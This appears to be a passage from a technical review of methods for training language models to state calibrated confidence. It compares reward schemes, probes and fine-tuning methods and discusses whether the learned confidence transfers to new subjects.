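The threshold rule and the Brier reward are closely related. Suppose a model answers whenever the threshold is below its stated confidence *q*, and an examiner averages its score over all thresholds, giving threshold *t* a weight of 2(1 − *t*). The average scores are

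$$\text{right: } \int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 2q - q^2 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$$

Damani and colleagues use these rewards. Tan and colleagues prove more generally that averaging the rule with any non-negative weights never gives a model an incentive to misstate its confidence or to answer wrongly on purpose. The choice of weights still matters in practice, as some of their rewards left models more overconfident than others did.

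### Confidence before and after reasoning

Several later methods keep the Brier penalty but change where the model states its confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence from the reasoning as well as from the answer. *CALIBER*, from Cohere's research lab, has the model state one confidence before the reasoning and another after the answer. It trains the first towards the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second towards 100% if that answer is right and 0% if it is wrong.

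The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems with numerical answers. At first the models learned the early confidence less well than the other. All attempts at a problem share the same early target, so the early confidence had little effect on which attempts earned more reward, and it collapsed to a handful of values. The researchers solved this by training the early confidence alone for the first 400 of 500 steps (100 for the larger model).

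On mathematics, the smaller model's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806. A version of Damani and colleagues' method scored 0.092 and 0.753 under the same conditions, and the best-calibrated competing method had an ECE of 0.059. The smaller model's accuracy was 78.0%, about one percentage point lower than with a reward for correctness alone. The results for every method are slightly better than they would be on new problems, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which training checkpoint to report.

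For the larger model, *CALIBER* had an ECE of 0.022 and an AUROC of 0.797. A competing method that stated its confidence only before answering had almost the same ECE, 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

The team swapped the targets between the two positions to check whether matching them mattered. On mathematics, the swap raised the larger model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.087 but slightly lowered the smaller model's, from 0.028 to 0.024. On three non-mathematics datasets, it raised ECE for both models. The second confidence responded slightly to the answer. On the non-mathematics datasets, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points after a right answer and lowered it by 3.6 points after a wrong one.

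### Signalling doubt during reasoning

When a model states its confidence only at the end, it is too late to correct the reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a marker of uncertainty that the model can write while still reasoning, so that another program can look up the missing fact.

For the confidence *q* stated at the end, they gave a reward of 2*q* − *q*² if the answer was right and −*q*² if it was wrong, as Damani and colleagues did. After training, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The trained model's Brier score was 0.166, better than the 0.230 it would have scored by always stating 36%, so it had not just learned to state low numbers.

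The model earned 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it. If *p* is the chance of being right, the model averages 3.5*p* points with the marker and 7*p* − 2 without it, so it scores higher on average by signalling doubt when *p* is below about 57%. This threshold rule is much like Kalai and colleagues', except that the model still has to answer.

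Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% with training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but this doesn't show that the model reasoned better, because the share of responses ending with the required answer line rose too, from 58.9% to 99.9%. If responses without that line counted as wrong, accuracy among the responses that had it was about 30% before training and 29% after.

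### Reading the number instead of sampling it

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that Qwen3-8B still stated only a handful of confidence values after training with a Brier reward, and that right and wrong answers often shared the same value. One remedy that needs no further training is to average over all the values the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities, instead of using the single value it wrote. For a model rewarded only for correct mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 but left ECE at about 0.19.

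Fan and colleagues went further and reserved two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the first token's share of their combined probability:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{high})}{P(\text{high}) + P(\text{low})}$$

This number varies smoothly, and training can reduce its squared error directly. A reward for a written number scores only the number the model sampled, which makes learning noisier. In one run on mathematics, the new method had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933, compared with averages of 0.159 and 0.831 for Damani and colleagues' reward. However, users need the token probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

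### Teaching a small model its own success rate

Ordinary fine-tuning can also train stated confidence without a reward. Jon-Paul Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then trained it to give an answer followed by a confidence that depended on how many of the ten answers were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

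The registered plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, Cacioli had kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had high target confidences, so the model could fit the training data by always stating 95%.

When Cacioli put the other 893 questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidences stayed at 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching confidences to questions. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. The wrong answers in the new training data probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy had fallen just as much without them. This second attempt was not part of the registered plan and used only one model and one training run.

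The rescued model discriminated fairly well between right and wrong answers but was not well calibrated. Almost all its stated confidences were 5% or 95%, and those answers were right 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. As with model C, relabelling the two values would be enough to calibrate it.

Cacioli describes the training as compressing ten samples into one, and compares the AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten samples. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten answers were right, not how many agreed. That count requires the answer key. The fairer comparison is with the model's uncertainty over the first token of its answer, which also took a single pass and had an AUROC of 0.701.

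### What each method needs

The table shows what each method requires and what it achieved. Each pair of figures gives the result before and after the method was applied. The pairs come from different models and datasets, so they show the size of each improvement but not which method is best. For *CALIBER* and the two-token method, "before" means a model trained only for correct answers. Miao and Ungar steered stated confidence towards a probe's estimate, which requires access to activations as well as marked answers.

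| Method | Access needed | Marked answers needed | Effect on calibration | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Confidence scores | Yes, from similar questions | Large where the curve fits | None, or a slight loss from ties |
| Asking for an analysis | Chat window | No | ECE 0.37 to 0.34 | Unclear |
| Sampling | Chat window, about ten times the cost | No | Good in base models, often overconfident in tuned ones | Often better than stated confidence |
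| Separate classifier | Questions and responses, plus a second model | Yes | ECE 0.37 to 0.07 | AUROC 0.50 to 0.66 |
| Brier reward (Damani and colleagues) | Model weights | Yes | ECE 0.37 to 0.03 | AUROC 0.50 to 0.69 |
| *CALIBER*, 7 billion parameters | Model weights | Yes, with several attempts per question | ECE 0.211 to 0.028 | AUROC 0.502 to 0.806 |
| Two-token confidence (Fan and colleagues) | Model weights and token probabilities | Yes | ECE 0.199 to 0.094 | AUROC 0.775 to 0.933 |
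| Marker during reasoning | Model weights | Yes | Gives no probability | Flags 59% of wrong answers, up from 38% |
| Fine-tuning on success rates | Model weights | Yes, with ten attempts per question | Still poor, ECE about 0.18 | AUROC 0.554 to 0.774 |

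## What calibration training teaches, and whether it carries over to new subjects

Most methods for training confidence use answers to one kind of question, marked right or wrong. A model could do well in this training just by learning how often it is right about each topic, and a test on new subjects would reveal this.

However, some shortcuts work in every subject. If a model is usually right when it strongly favours one answer, it can use the strength of that preference as its confidence anywhere. It would then do fairly well on new subjects but still be confident in the wrong answers it strongly favours, so a good transfer test has to check those errors separately.

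### Training ten models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, ran such a test on ten small open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. Two of the three question sets had both a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets.

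They put each topic entirely in either the training set or the test set. In medicine, for example, the models trained on topics such as surgery and pharmacology and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and skin. In arithmetic, the models trained on tasks including one-digit addition and multiplication by larger numbers, and were tested on multiplication by a one-digit number.

Each model saw a question and its options and had to predict its own accuracy before answering. Accuracy means the probability that the original model assigned to the right option, so it can be anywhere from 0 to 1. To reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy, the researchers trained a small add-on to the network and a layer that outputs a single number. The trained copy could no longer answer questions.

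Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training, because the first figure comes from percentages that the models wrote and the second from the added layer.

### What the trained confidence follows

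Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which is how far a model concentrates its probability on one option, whether or not that option is right. If the model gives option *j* the probability $p_j$ and there are *M* options,

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability.

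Suppose a question has four options, the first is right, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.94, 0.02 and 0.02. The sum in the numerator is 0.29 and ln 4 is 1.39, so the consistency is 1 − 0.29/1.39 = 0.79, while the accuracy is 0.02. If the second option were right, the consistency would still be 0.79, but the accuracy would be 0.94. A confidence that follows consistency is equally high in both cases, so it doesn't show that the model is wrong in the first.

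This is largely what happened in medicine. For Qwen3.5-9B, the trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions that the model reliably got wrong. It also never fell below 25%, the level of chance, even on the many questions where accuracy did. To go below 25%, the trained copy would have had to detect that the favoured option was probably wrong.

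In arithmetic, the same model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The table gives averages over all ten models. A positive difference means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency.

| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | New kind of arithmetic | +0.27 |
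| Arithmetic | Academic and medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | New topics in the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Academic or medical | All five test sets | −0.13 |

The confidence of models trained on other subjects matched consistency even on arithmetic, so the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. Yax and colleagues attribute it to distance from the training data. They measured how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the more the confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49.

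Much of that correlation seems to depend on arithmetic, where the questions are very similar. When the researchers retrained the models with the added layer halfway through the network, on arithmetic confidence no longer followed accuracy much better than consistency, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. The distance effect is therefore less general than it first appeared.

The retraining was meant to rule out a trivial explanation. The last layers of a network produce its token probabilities, so confidence read from those layers might follow consistency only because it is read so close to where the probabilities are produced. When confidence was read from a middle layer instead, the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but on academic and medical questions confidence still followed consistency just as strongly.

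The models also learned to match their confidence to consistency first. On academic and medical questions, the correlation between the two peaked early in training. With more training, confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still followed consistency on the test topics. The later training evidently taught the models how well they did on particular questions, which didn't help on other topics.

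### Why consistency can give good calibration and still miss errors

Confidence that follows consistency can be well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions, and on each it gives one option a probability of 0.94 and the others 0.02 each, as in the example above. If the favoured option is right on 85 of the questions, the model's average accuracy is 0.85 × 0.94 + 0.15 × 0.02, or about 0.80. A confidence of 80% on every question is therefore calibrated, although it is no lower on the 15 questions where the favoured option is wrong.

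In a new subject, the favoured option might be right on only 50 of 100 such questions. Average accuracy would then be 0.48, so the same confidence of 0.80 would be 32 percentage points too high, though the answers the model gives more consistently might still be more likely to be right.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports a case like this in a test of transfer from mathematics to factual questions. Agreement among a model's sampled answers, a confidence measure that requires no training, had a fairly good AUROC of 0.739 on the factual questions but a poor ECE of 0.322.

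Marked answers from an old subject may not be enough to correct a model's confidence on a new one. *BaseCal* (2026) found that temperature scaling failed when accuracy differed between datasets. The paper's own method learns from a model's activations and needs questions but no marked answers. Its expected calibration error was almost the same on new datasets as on familiar ones, with an average difference of 0.0005.

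### First-person and third-person signals

Yax and colleagues describe consistency as a first-person signal because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge because a model learns it from a record of its results, as an observer could. In their view, consistency generalises because a model has access to its beliefs but not to the truth, and it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one.

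The first half of this reading is plausible, but "first-person" need not mean privileged knowledge, since an outsider can also estimate a model's consistency by sampling its answers. Ashuach and colleagues compared a model's own activations with another model's, but this study did not. Learning to predict consistency is also close to the self-prediction that Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration requires.

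The second half fits the academic and medical training questions, but it doesn't explain the arithmetic result well. All the arithmetic test questions belonged to one category, so a record of accuracy by category would give them all the same confidence, which couldn't correlate with accuracy. The size of the numbers would predict accuracy better, but it can't show which of four shuffled options is right. A rough estimate wouldn't identify the right option either, because the researchers made the wrong ones by changing digits in the right answer, usually not the first or last.

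The trained copy probably had to work out which option was right in order to predict so precisely how much probability the original model had put on it, and it had 108,000 training questions to learn from. If so, the training taught it to evaluate arithmetic answers, and this skill didn't transfer because knowing how to multiply doesn't help with ophthalmology questions. Replacing the right option with another wrong one would test this explanation, because a copy that had learned to find the right answer should then lower its confidence sharply.

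The study's setup also limits how far the finding extends. The researchers compressed the models to four bits per parameter, which can make them less accurate, and didn't let them reason in writing. They also asked for confidence before the answer, so the models had no finished answer to evaluate. Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its wrong answers when shown them afterwards, so a model trained to rate its finished answers might catch some of the errors that these models missed.

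### Training on finished answers

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), did train models on finished answers. The researchers used Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They collected about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 datasets, marked them, and trained an add-on to predict whether each answer was right. Training on about 1,000 marked answers was enough to beat prompting and sampling.

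The trained confidence carried over in three ways. It worked about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost none. It mostly held up when questions changed between multiple-choice and open-ended formats, whereas a probe on unchanged activations did not carry over well from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. It was also lower on questions with no known answer, a type the training had not covered.

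Kapoor and colleagues also tested what the models had learned. They kept each training question and its mark but replaced the model's answer with a wrong option. A model trained this way could learn that certain topics often lead to errors, but not how a right answer differs from a wrong one. This training worked surprisingly well, about as well as the probe, but much worse than training on the real answers. The models trained on real answers had therefore learned both which topics are hard and something about how answers fit questions.

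The result is fairly good evidence of answer evaluation. It doesn't conflict with the findings of Yax and colleagues, whose models had no answer to evaluate and trained on one dataset at a time. But Kapoor and colleagues didn't separate accuracy from consistency, so part of the transfer may have come from consistency. What the models learned was not specific to themselves, since Mistral 7B was better at ranking Llama 2 7B's answers than Llama was. Xiao and colleagues later found the same pattern with larger models.

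### Transfer in larger models

Evidence from models with 70 billion parameters also suggests that consistency is the signal that transfers best to new tasks. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one kind of probe to predict whether a model's answer was right and another to predict whether the model's semantic entropy was high, meaning that its sampled answers differed in meaning. On familiar tasks, the two were about equally good at detecting wrong answers. On new tasks, the entropy probes' AUROC was higher by 0.079 for Llama 2 70B with short answers and by 0.062 for Llama 3 70B with full sentences.

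Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier than accuracy to read from activations because it is a property of the model, or that accuracy probes pick up features specific to their training data. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and their entropy probe's estimated probability of high entropy fell, even though the probe was trained without such passages.

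Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence. For each question, they sampled several answers from the model, measured the share that matched the most common answer, and calculated how often answers with that share were correct. They then trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on the first three datasets together.

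| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions), new | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine), new | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| LegalBench (law), new | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

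Discrimination improved on all three new subjects, but only by 0.04 to 0.06. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on TruthfulQA. The model may have been overconfident there because it repeated misconceptions consistently, or it may have become underconfident because it had trained partly on questions it mostly got wrong.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to state the raw share of agreeing answers. Its AUROC hardly changed, but its ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.31. The ranking of answers by confidence therefore came from consistency, and the marked answers mainly set the scale of the confidence scores.

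Training on one confidence task did not reliably help with another. A model trained to rate single answers was no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right, and a model trained to choose was no better at rating. This is evidence against the idea that the training gives a model one general sense of its own reliability. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks raised its AUROC on the new subjects to between 0.66 and 0.79.

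Broader training data and larger models may help transfer to new subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that probes trained on varied trivia transferred better than probes trained on narrow sets such as Olympic medals. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B, their largest model, worked across the most pairs of datasets. Training only on mathematics in *CALIBER* also improved calibration on science and trivia questions. But *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that its probes did not transfer stably between factual recall, logic and mathematics, although they did transfer between datasets that required similar reasoning.

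### Whether confident errors leave a trace

Probes can detect some of the errors that a model makes with high consistency, at least on familiar questions, although Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 4B gave many trivia answers with a semantic entropy of zero, some right and some wrong. A probe trained on answers marked right or wrong often assigned a higher risk to the wrong ones.

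Over all the trivia questions, the probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844) but a lower one for Llama 3.2 3B (0.813 against 0.884). Phillips and colleagues tested the probe on the kind of questions it was trained on, so it may have learned which of them models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. That would fit the local accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues describe.

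A method that needs no marked answers offers a stronger challenge. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposed that a model stores well-supported facts more robustly than confident errors. The researchers calculated the gradient of a model's answer, which shows how small changes to the network's parameters would affect the probability of that answer. They then added random noise to the numbers representing the question and recalculated the gradient. A large gradient that changed direction suggested an error.

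They tested this on questions where a model had given much the same answer five times. For Llama 3 8B, the new method's AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.78 on three factual datasets, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. A simpler version of semantic entropy came within 0.005 of the new method on one dataset, so some of these answers probably still varied. Even so, the gradients seem to contain information about confident errors that can't be found by checking whether answers agree.

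This doesn't show that the model can use the information. Researchers with access to the parameters can measure the fragility, but a network doesn't calculate gradients when it answers a question, so the fragility may not be able to affect the model's stated confidence. Liew and colleagues also warn that their method may flag rare facts as errors, because a model may have memorised them in the same fragile way.
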